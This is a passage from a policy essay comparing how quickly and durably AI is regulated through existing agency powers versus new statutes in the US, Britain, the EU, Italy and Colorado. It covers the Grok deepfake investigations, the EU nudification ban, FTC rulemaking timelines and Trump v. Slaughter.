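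Before writing such a rule, an agency would have to show that a type of algorithm created a significant risk to something like economic opportunity or access to health care. It could then set requirements on accuracy, transparency, privacy or discrimination, or let people opt out of the automated decision. Engler called the types that qualified "Critical Algorithmic Systems".

The EEOC can already subpoena records when it investigates a complaint, but it cannot require employers to test their hiring software for biased results. Under Engler's plan, it could study a common kind of résumé screener and then require every employer that used one to test it. Applicants would benefit even if they never learned why software had rejected them.

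MacCarthy called the plan a valuable addition to the existing approach and urged Congress to take it up quickly, but he had two reservations. He saw no need for agencies to prove that they were addressing particular kinds of harm, because Congress would already have decided which agencies needed the new powers. He also objected to giving an agency authority over discrimination or privacy if that was not already part of its job.

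His second reservation is the stronger one. For example, an agency that understands aviation may know little about privacy, and companies could face several agencies with different views of it. Dropping the requirement to show harm seems less wise after *Loper Bright*. A judge would be more likely to uphold a rule if Congress had said which harms justified it and the agency had found evidence of them.

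FedScoop's *A new idea for AI regulation* describes the plan as a deliberately imperfect solution. The plan would repair some of the clearest weaknesses in consumer protection and civil rights law without making legislators define AI for the whole economy. It would do much less about a model that is dangerous before anyone puts it to a particular use, because no existing regulator is responsible for it at that stage. The plan would also need an act of Congress, and a future EEOC that opposed disparate impact claims could decline to use its new powers.

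## What do Britain and the European Union show?

In March 2023 the British government decided to leave AI to its existing regulators, without giving them the kind of new powers Engler proposed for American agencies. By then, the European Union had spent almost two years writing a general AI statute.

### Britain's existing regulators

The British white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The regulators for fields such as data protection, finance and communications were to apply these principles under the laws they already enforced. The principles had no legal force. The government expected to pass a law later requiring regulators to take account of them, but worried that legislating too early would hold back innovation. In February 2024 it asked the main regulators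 to publish their plans for AI and offered £10 million to build their expertise.

Some regulators were already using their existing powers. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, told Snap that it might have to stop offering its chatbot because the company had not properly assessed the privacy risks to children. Snap produced a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024. The competition authority spent more than a year examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, then concluded in March 2025 that it could not review the partnership under merger law.

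A shared principle does not give a regulator power over anyone it does not already regulate. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, pointed out in 2023 that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator of their own to apply the principles. The plan also created no duties for the developers of the most powerful models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests such models, but it relies on companies to grant access voluntarily.

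The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for those developers. A year and a half later, it had not introduced a bill, and Britain still has no general AI statute.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, judged that existing legislation gave some protection but was "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* illustrates. The Act bans "unacceptable" uses, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, such as recruitment and lending, but requires providers to manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. For limited-risk uses, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The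 Act adds no duties for spam filters and most other software.

ChatGPT appeared while EU legislators were still debating the AI Act, and they added separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, none of which is required by any American federal statute.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
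| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| August 2026 | Transparency duties apply, and the Commission starts enforcing the Act |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products apply (originally August 2027) |

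The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Act leaves much of the detail about high-risk systems to technical standards. The Commission had asked two standards bodies to write them by August 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities to enforce the rules. Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Arba Kokalari, who helped lead the negotiations for Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

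A European who suspects that hiring software is biased must therefore rely on older discrimination and data protection laws until at least December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act. In this area, the EU has so far governed AI much as Britain does.

### The Grok images in Britain

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X let users edit photographs with Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI. People used it to undress women and children in pictures and posted the results on X. According to Eunews, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images, including more than 20,000 of children.

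Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026, and opened a formal investigation a week later. It relied on the Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

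These powers cover the spread of images on X much better than they cover Grok itself. In February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not regulate a chatbot that lets users talk only to the chatbot, does not search the internet, and cannot produce pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot generates. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for letting people share the images, but it could not investigate the making of illegal images on the separate Grok app. It could only consider whether the app needed age checks for pornography.

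This gap was in a statute that Parliament passed almost a year after ChatGPT's release. Parliament wrote it for users sharing content with each other, so it did not cover a conversation between one person and a machine. Data protection law, which is older, had no such limit. An edited photograph of a real person involves personal data, so on February 3 the ICO opened its own investigation into X and xAI, covering both how they developed Grok and how they deployed it.

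Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime. On February 6 it also became a crime to create or request one, under a provision that Parliament had passed in 2025 but that had not taken effect when the scandal began. Later that month the government said it would bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. In September Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

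X said within weeks that it had taken steps to address the problem, so the investigation may have had some effect before any ruling. According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom also found in passing that some accounts could see pornography without an age check, which X fixed. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content so that it could finish sooner. Nine months after opening the case, it had not issued even a provisional decision.

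### The Grok images in the EU

The Commission opened its case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including the spread of illegal content. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that X had to submit a special risk assessment before launching any Grok feature with a critical impact on those risks. EU law thus already required action before any harm occurred, at least for a chatbot built into a large platform.

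X does not seem to have taken that duty very seriously. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although it was part of the network. In one report, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. If the Commission disagrees, or never decides, other platforms could leave their chatbots out of their reports.

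She also doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not vigorously enforced the ones it had. The Commission's record partly supports her. It opened an investigation of Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on December 3, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of Meta's worldwide turnover. The Commission did fine X €120 million in 2025, after a two-year investigation into its blue checkmarks and other matters. X challenged the fine in court, and the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge in September 2026, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The Grok case was still undecided in early December.

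But faster enforcement would not have closed every gap. The DSA mainly addresses how platforms spread such images, as AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* notes. It therefore does little about a small website that undresses people in photographs and sends the result to one customer. The original AI Act did not ban such websites either. It required people who publish deepfakes to label them, but a label is little help to a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her. Michael McNamara, who also led the negotiations for Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a "lacuna in the law" and treated the Omnibus as an opportunity to fill it.

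### The ban on nudification tools

Legislators added the ban to the Omnibus in the spring, and it has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A company may not offer a system built for this purpose, or a general system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system's safeguards are inadequate. Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

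Because xAI did not sell Grok as a nudification app, the relevant rule is the one on foreseeable outcomes. Regulators can ask whether ordinary users could reliably produce these images and whether xAI had taken reasonable precautions, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. They do not have to show that xAI wanted the images or that anyone shared them. The FTC reasoned similarly about Rite Aid's facial recognition, but here legislators have already identified the harm and required the precautions.

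The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes from the ban realistic pictures of partly nude people if no intimate parts are visible and nothing sexually explicit is happening. Many of the Grok images put women in bikinis, so some would probably still be lawful to generate under the AI Act, however humiliating, although data protection law might apply.

The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over AI built into very large platforms and over most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The office would therefore handle Grok, while national authorities would pursue most independent nudification apps. In June, one national communications regulator said the EU had not yet fully defined how this division would work in practice, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*.

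On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too soon to judge a law, but many of these sites have little reason to obey a regulator that cannot easily find their owners. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading, which may achieve more than fining the sites.

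### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority acted much faster in 2023, under a law that predated ChatGPT. On March 30, four months after the chatbot's release, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no evident legal basis for using that data to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy the next day.

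The Italian authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016. The GDPR applies to almost any use of personal data and lets national authorities impose a "temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The authority could therefore give the order first and investigate afterward. Because OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, Italy did not have to leave the case to another country's regulator.

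In April the authority listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI published a clearer privacy notice, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on April 28. The authority had obtained these changes in a month, but it had not settled whether OpenAI could lawfully train a model on personal data from the internet.

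In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority concluded that OpenAI had, among other GDPR violations, trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then the company had been offering its new privacy controls for almost three years. The GDPR worked well for emergency intervention, but it has so far been disappointing as a source of settled rules for training AI.

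### What carries over to the United States

An American agency could not easily copy Italy. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and the FTC cannot order a company to suspend a product during an investigation. The agency would have to persuade a judge to issue an injunction. Legislators wrote the GDPR's reach and emergency powers into the law in advance, so Italy's action is better evidence for passing broad privacy laws than for reading Section 5 more ambitiously.

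Courts are also a greater obstacle in the United States. British judges interpret statutes for themselves, but they have no major questions doctrine and cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. EU courts can annul a law or a Commission decision, and X is asking them to annul its fine. Neither Britain nor the EU has anything quite like the First Amendment, which could block an American version of Ofcom's duties or of the nudification ban if it were worded too broadly. The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoids some of this risk by dealing with particular images that people report.

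Starting with existing regulators is also safer in Britain than in the United States because the British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons. If Ofcom finds a gap in its powers, ministers can normally get Parliament to close it. An American agency in the same position needs the support of the House, usually sixty senators, and the president, so Congress can fail to act even when most of its members want to. A British government may still not legislate, as the missing AI bill shows.

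The EU's experience is also relevant to whether Congress should preempt state AI laws. The AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states and largely prevents them from adding their own requirements for the same systems, which is roughly what American supporters of preemption want. But the Act also set common duties, while a federal statute that only blocked state AI laws would put no duties in their place. The Omnibus also delayed the strictest of the EU's duties after the Act had limited what national governments could do in the meantime. If Congress preempted state laws as soon as a bill passed but postponed the federal duties in the same way, Americans could go years without the state laws or the federal duties meant to replace them.

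## Which route is faster, and which lasts longer?

Italy quickly used an older law against ChatGPT, but this settled little, while the EU's AI Act will take years to apply in full. Whether old or new law is faster therefore depends on what counts as the end of the process, and a quick result may not last.

### Three ways to time the law

Speed can be measured in three ways, each starting from the harm. The time to first action ends when an official takes a legal step, such as suing a company or ruling on what a statute means. The time to a duty ends when a company must change what it does or risk a penalty. The time to an answer ends when an appeals court decides whether the law covers the conduct, so that other companies can plan around the decision.

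The table applies these measures to eight attempts at regulation. Timing for each attempt starts at the harm or the product's first use if that has a clear date, and otherwise at the first official step.

| Attempt | Clock starts | First action | Duty | Answer in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI voices in robocalls (TCPA) | FCC inquiry, November 15, 2023 | 85 days | Already in force | Not settled |
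| Wyndham's data breaches (Section 5) | First break-in, 2008 | About 4 years | About 7 years, for Wyndham only | About 7 years |
| Rite Aid's facial recognition (Section 5) | First use, 2012 | 11 years | 11 years, for Rite Aid only | None, because Rite Aid settled |
| ChatGPT in Italy (GDPR) | Release, November 2022 | 4 months | 4 months, for OpenAI only | Not settled |
| Click-to-cancel rule (Section 18) | Advance notice, October 2019 | Does not apply | Final rule after 5 years, but its main parts never took effect | Almost 6 years |
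| EU ban on nudification tools (new law) | Grok images, December 2025 | 1 month, under an older law | 11 months | Not settled |
| Colorado's AI Act (new law) | Bill, April 2024 | Does not apply | Almost 2 years and 9 months, after a rewrite | Not settled |
| EU duties for high-risk systems (new law) | Proposal, April 2021 | Does not apply | More than 6½ years | Not settled |

Existing law allows a much faster first action, because an agency can use it as soon as someone notices a problem. The FCC released its ruling on AI voices 85 days after opening its inquiry and only 18 days after the fake Biden call, partly because it had started work before the call. But an existing statute does not guarantee that anyone will look for violations. The FTC sued Rite Aid only after the company had used facial recognition for eight years and then stopped.

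An old statute that plainly covers the conduct is the fastest route to a duty, because the duty exists before the harm does. Callers needed consent to use artificial voices long before the FCC mentioned AI. If the coverage is less clear, an agency usually has to proceed against one company at a time, and other companies can wait for the outcome. Imposing a duty on a whole industry normally takes a rule or a statute, and a legislature can be quicker than an agency. The EU's ban on nudification tools began to apply eleven months after the Grok scandal, while the Commission's case against X under the Digital Services Act was still undecided. But the ban's sponsors were lucky that the Commission had proposed the Omnibus a month before the scandal, which let them add the ban to a bill already under consideration.

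Neither route gives a quick answer in court. After the FTC sued Wyndham, the dispute over the agency's authority over data security took three years to reach an appeals court, and the dispute over broadband lasted almost 23 years. A new statute can settle on the day it passes whether an agency has a power, as the tobacco statute did in 2009, but opponents then turn to constitutional objections. xAI, for example, sued over Colorado's law and Minnesota's nudification ban before either took effect.

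### How long does a federal rule take?

*It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking* (Lubbers, 2015) provides the best measurements of FTC rulemaking. It compares rules the FTC made under the Magnuson-Moss procedure in Section 18 with rules Congress let it make through ordinary notice and comment.

| Group of FTC rules | Number | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Rules begun before Magnuson-Moss and still in force in 2015 | 10 | 2.9 years |
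| New rules under Magnuson-Moss | 7 | 5.6 years |
| Amendments under Magnuson-Moss | 9 | 5.3 years |
| Rules under the ordinary procedure | 12 | 287 days |

The twelve ordinary rules dealt with substantial issues. One protected children's privacy online and took 190 days. When the FTC revised its telemarketing rule in 2002, it received 64,000 comments and still finished in 364 days. The slowest of the twelve, on spam email, took about three years, which pulls up the average; the median was 190 days.

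Lubbers timed the two procedures from different starting points. He timed ordinary rules from the formal proposal, but Magnuson-Moss rules from the advance notice, where there was one, because the FTC has to publish it. This makes the most difference for the amendments. Timing them from the formal proposal, using the dates he gives, cuts their average from 5.3 years to about 4.3. The gap between the two procedures narrows but remains very large.

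It is harder to say how much of the gap the procedure caused. The FTC completed a rule on home insulation in 647 days under the 1975 version of Magnuson-Moss, before Congress added more steps in 1980. Its rules on consumer credit and used cars each took almost nine years, but they began under activist commissioners in the 1970s and ended under President Reagan's appointees, who were more skeptical of regulation. The FTC's quick rule on impersonation suggests that the strength of the opposition matters too.

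The comparison also makes new legislation look faster than it is if the 287 days are counted without the time Congress took beforehand. The FTC could use the ordinary procedure only because Congress had already passed a statute that set out what the rule should achieve and exempted it from Magnuson-Moss. If an AI statute told the FTC to write a rule, the total time would be however long Congress took to pass the statute, plus perhaps a year. That would be much faster than Section 18 if Congress acted quickly, but if Congress took a decade, the FTC would have done better to start under Section 18 at once.

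### How officials and legislators undo each instrument

An agency can withdraw a policy statement about as easily as it issued it, usually by a vote of its leaders and without public comment. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in one notice in 2025. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC, complained about the commission's "on-again, off-again, on-again" statements on unfair competition, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteur's Report "The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter"* (2026). Other former officials on her panel defended those statements, but the statements' history suggests a company could not rely on one for long.

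A declaratory ruling is somewhat more durable because the statute behind it stays in force. The agency can still issue a different ruling, or grant an exemption without changing its interpretation, as Club for Growth has asked the FCC to do for political robocalls.

The FTC can reopen and change a consent order if the facts or the law have changed, or if it thinks the public interest requires it. The company has little reason to object when the commission wants to release it from an order, and consumers normally have no contract or judgment of their own to enforce. The FTC ended the Rytr order this way.

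A binding rule is harder to remove. The agency generally has to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons that will survive in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. The FTC has to follow the Magnuson-Moss procedure to repeal a Section 18 rule, just as it does to write one. The steps that make these rules slow to write also make them harder for a later commission to repeal.

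Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent rule by a resolution that senators cannot filibuster. It has about 60 working days to do so, and if the agency finishes the rule near the end of a session, the next Congress gets a new period. The president has to sign the resolution or Congress has to override a veto, so the act matters most just after a new president takes office. In 2017 Congress used it to cancel the FCC's privacy rules for broadband companies. After a cancellation, the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. An agency that rushes out an AI rule in a president's last months could therefore lose both the rule and the power to issue a similar one.

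Repealing a federal statute takes a vote of both chambers and the president's signature, and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so supporters of an old law need far fewer allies to keep it than opponents need to repeal it. The TCPA has lasted 35 years. The 1980 ban on FTC rules about unfair advertising to children is still in force, although the dispute behind it ended long ago. But a statute can lose much of its practical effect without being repealed if Congress cuts the enforcing agency's budget or the agency stops bringing certain cases, as the EEOC did with disparate impact.

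### Late challenges to old rules

An agency rule that has stood for many years may be less secure than it used to be. *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024) concerned the general six-year deadline for suing the federal government. Most appeals courts had counted the six years from when the agency issued its rule. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, opened in 2018 and sued in 2021 over a 2011 rule on the fees that merchants pay for debit card purchases. Six Supreme Court justices held that the six years begin when the rule first injures the person suing, so the truck stop had sued in time.

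A business founded in 2026 may therefore be able to challenge a rule that has been in force since the 1990s. This helps AI companies, many of which are younger than the rules they have to obey. If no court has upheld the rule before, the judge will also interpret the statute without *Chevron* deference. Justice Jackson, dissenting, expected the two changes together to produce a "tsunami of lawsuits". The truck stop won before a trial judge in August 2025, fourteen years after the Federal Reserve issued the rule, but the judge put his decision on hold for an appeal.

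*Corner Post* matters less for the FTC and the FCC than for many other agencies, because the Court interpreted the general deadline for challenging rules and left special deadlines in place. Congress gave challengers only 60 days to seek review of an FTC rule under Section 18 or of most FCC orders. Rules on fair lending and fair housing generally have no special deadline, so they are more exposed to late challenges. A legislature that wants a new AI rule to last could write a short deadline for challenges into the statute.

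### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress also tried to make the FTC's policy steadier through its rules for appointing and removing commissioners. Five commissioners from both parties would serve staggered seven-year terms, and a president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

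Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the limit on removing FTC commissioners is unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to fire the people who use it for him. The FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. In 1935, the Court had upheld the same limit in *Humphrey's Executor*, reasoning that the FTC's work was not really executive. Roberts concluded that little of that decision still stood, and the Court overruled what remained.

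The justices left the FTC and its powers intact, and Roberts left open whether some agencies with a different history might keep their protection from removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day, but that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions at will.

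The law firm Alston & Bird, in *Supreme Court Expands President's Power to Remove FTC Commissioners* (2026), told businesses to expect enforcement priorities to shift more readily between administrations. Two days after the ruling, the FTC published its proposed statement on AI accuracy. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, observed that the statement closely tracks the administration's AI agenda. It is a fair example of what a commission without dissenters may produce. The ruling cannot have been the main cause, though, since Trump had ordered the statement the previous December and had already removed the Democratic commissioners.

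Independence sometimes delayed a policy reversal by months, but it did not prevent one. New presidents could already choose the FTC's chair on their first day. In January 2025 the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans, but its chair, Lina Khan, resigned within weeks, as departing chairs customarily do. Trump could then have gained a majority by getting a replacement through the Senate. The FCC, which presidents also treated as independent, reversed itself on broadband three times between 2015 and 2024.

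The larger loss may be the incentive to compromise. Slaughter told a conference in August that minority commissioners had encouraged chairs to seek bipartisan agreement, and that the resulting decisions lasted longer. Two AI cases fit her account: all five commissioners approved the DoNotPay order, which still stands, whereas the Rytr order passed 3–2 and its opponents later canceled it. But two cases prove little, and DoNotPay was also a much easier case legally. Ohlhausen agreed that the FTC had benefited from compromise but attributed this more to custom than to job protection. She thought the custom had begun to weaken under President Biden. If she is right, a future president could restore the custom without a change in the law.

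Slaughter also described a transition that could leave the FTC unable to do much. If a Republican president appoints only Republicans and a Democrat wins the next election, the sitting commissioners might resign or the new president might fire them, leaving nobody to run the agency until the Senate confirms replacements. An investigation of an AI company could stall for months, just when the company most wants to know what the new policy will be.

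Congress could still make the FTC's decisions more durable. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a supermajority of commissioners for some actions, so that the president's party would need a vote from the minority party. This would work only if the president had appointed minority-party commissioners, and it could stop the FTC from acting in an emergency. Former commission officials at the conference had similar doubts about requiring a minimum number of commissioners, because a president or the Senate could keep seats empty.

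Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, worried about what presidents could now do with broad statutes. Congress may have given independent commissions so much power because it thought presidents would not control them. As he did in the tariff case, Gorsuch warned that a president can veto a bill to take a power back, and he called the result a "ratchet effect". A broad grant of authority over AI could therefore last for generations while the policy made under it changed every four years.

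Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that both businesses and Congress had relied on some decisions being based on expertise and not just politics. Roberts answered that voters need to know whom to blame when an agency uses its power badly. A president who controls the FTC is easier to hold responsible, but that does little to help a company that has to design a product before an election and sell it afterward.

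### Will Loper Bright make the law steadier?

Roberts had made a different argument about stability two years earlier in *Loper Bright*. He wrote that *Chevron* left people trying to plan around agency action in an "eternal fog of uncertainty" because an agency could replace one reasonable reading of a statute with another. If judges decide what a statute means, a new president's appointees cannot change its meaning.

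The broadband dispute supports him, because a future FCC would find it much harder to persuade judges that the Sixth Circuit was wrong than to win another 3–2 vote.

A stable interpretation of a statute does not always protect the public. Under *Chevron*, a later administration could have reversed the EPA's repeal of its endangerment finding more easily. If the courts now agree with the EPA that the Clean Air Act never covered greenhouse gases from cars, only Congress or a later court can restore that authority. The same would be true if an appeals court held that Section 5 did not cover careless AI testing. An agency that brings a weak case too early can therefore lose its authority over the conduct as well as the case.

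Conflicts between courts, like the one over text messages and the TCPA, can also last for years if the Supreme Court does not take them up. Where Congress used words like "reasonable" or left a choice to an agency, successive administrations can still choose differently. And no ruling on what a statute means makes an agency enforce it. *Loper Bright* may well make a company's legal duties more stable, but *Slaughter* makes it less certain that the federal government will pursue a company that ignores them. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can bring some of those cases, but not under Section 5.

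### Colorado's AI Act

New statutes can be short-lived too. Colorado passed the first broad state law on discrimination by AI systems in 2024 and repealed it two years later without ever applying it.

Legislators introduced the bill on April 10, 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *Colorado Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), it would require developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and to give information about each system to the businesses that used it. Those businesses would also have to use reasonable care. Federal civil rights law lacks this kind of duty, which would have applied before anyone suffered discrimination.

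Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, only 37 days after its introduction. He did so "with reservations" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" the act before it took effect, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (2024). The act would not apply until February 1, 2026, which gave companies time to prepare but also gave critics almost two years to change it before anyone could see whether it worked.

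Colorado officials, including Governor Jared Polis, worried about the effect of the state's AI act on innovation and competition, CFO Dive reported. In 2025 legislators tried and failed to agree on a rewrite, and in a special session that August they postponed the act's effective date to June 30, 2026.

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Three days later a federal court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the act for the time being, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls this a temporary restraining order, which may give the impression that the judge had found xAI's arguments persuasive. In fact the state had agreed to hold off, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the attorney general himself confirmed he would not enforce the original act that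 summer.

The legislature then moved even faster than in 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that senators introduced a replacement on May 1 and passed it 34–1 on May 7. The House approved it 57–6 two days later, and Polis signed it on May 14. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) pointed out that the 2024 act never took effect, because the repeal came weeks before the June deadline.

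The replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and focuses on explaining decisions to the people they affect. If a covered tool contributes to a rejection for a job or a loan, the business must describe the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for meaningful human review. Businesses and developers must keep records for at least three years. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to correct a fixable problem.

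For a rejected applicant, this is still more than federal employment law provides. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also points to a provision that voids contract clauses in which one company agrees to cover another's liability for the other's discriminatory use of such tools, so a vendor could not make an employer pay for the vendor's discrimination. But an applicant can ask for a review only after the tool has contributed to a rejection, whereas the 2024 act was meant to make companies look for discrimination beforehand.

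Even the new law may not start on time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that its duties apply from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them. PPC Land reports that the April order covered both the 2024 act and any law amending it. The attorney general also has until January 1, 2027 to write rules on what companies must tell rejected applicants.

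The speed of the first vote therefore meant little, because legislators had agreed on a text but not on whether they wanted its main duty. A distant start date let them put off that argument. The EU did something similar with its high-risk duties. Companies that prepared early for Colorado's original act spent money on duties that disappeared, which gives them a reason to wait next time.

Federal AI legislation would be harder to pass than Colorado's and, once in force, harder to repeal. In Colorado, one party controlled both chambers and the governor's office throughout, and senators had no filibuster to overcome, so legislators could pass and repeal a law in a few weeks. A federal law would be most vulnerable after it passed but before it took effect, when companies had not yet adapted to it and nobody had begun to benefit. A bill with early duties for a few large developers would give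 Congress less time to back out, but also less time to correct mistakes.

### Failed bills and quiet enforcement

All these times come from an unrepresentative set of cases. Companies challenge an agency when a lot of money is at stake or the law is doubtful, so court cases make old statutes look slower and less reliable than they usually are. If a company reads the FCC's ruling on AI voices and starts asking for consent, nobody sues and nobody records the success.

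For legislation, the bias runs in the opposite direction and makes the process look faster than it is, because only bills that pass can be timed, and those tend to have had enough support already. Colorado's 37 days is not a reliable guide to how long a typical AI bill takes, since most never become law. Britain's missing AI bill, for example, has no completion time to include in an average.

Lubbers's average of 5.6 years has the same problem, because it covers only the seven Magnuson-Moss rules that the FTC finished. He also found six proceedings that the FTC abandoned after an average of almost nine years. Across all thirteen, the FTC spent an average of about seven years and produced a rule only a little more than half the time. Even after the FTC finished a rule, courts could send it back, as they did with most of its first Magnuson-Moss rule, on eyeglass advertising, and all of its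 rule on vocational schools.

A fair comparison would follow every AI bill from its introduction and every agency effort from its first memo, including those that failed. Nobody appears to have done this. Counting the failures would probably make legislation look much slower than the enacted laws suggest, and would probably make Section 18 rulemaking look slower too. Ordinary enforcement might look faster, since many companies settle or comply without going to court, but researchers would have trouble counting investigations that an agency dropped without announcing it.
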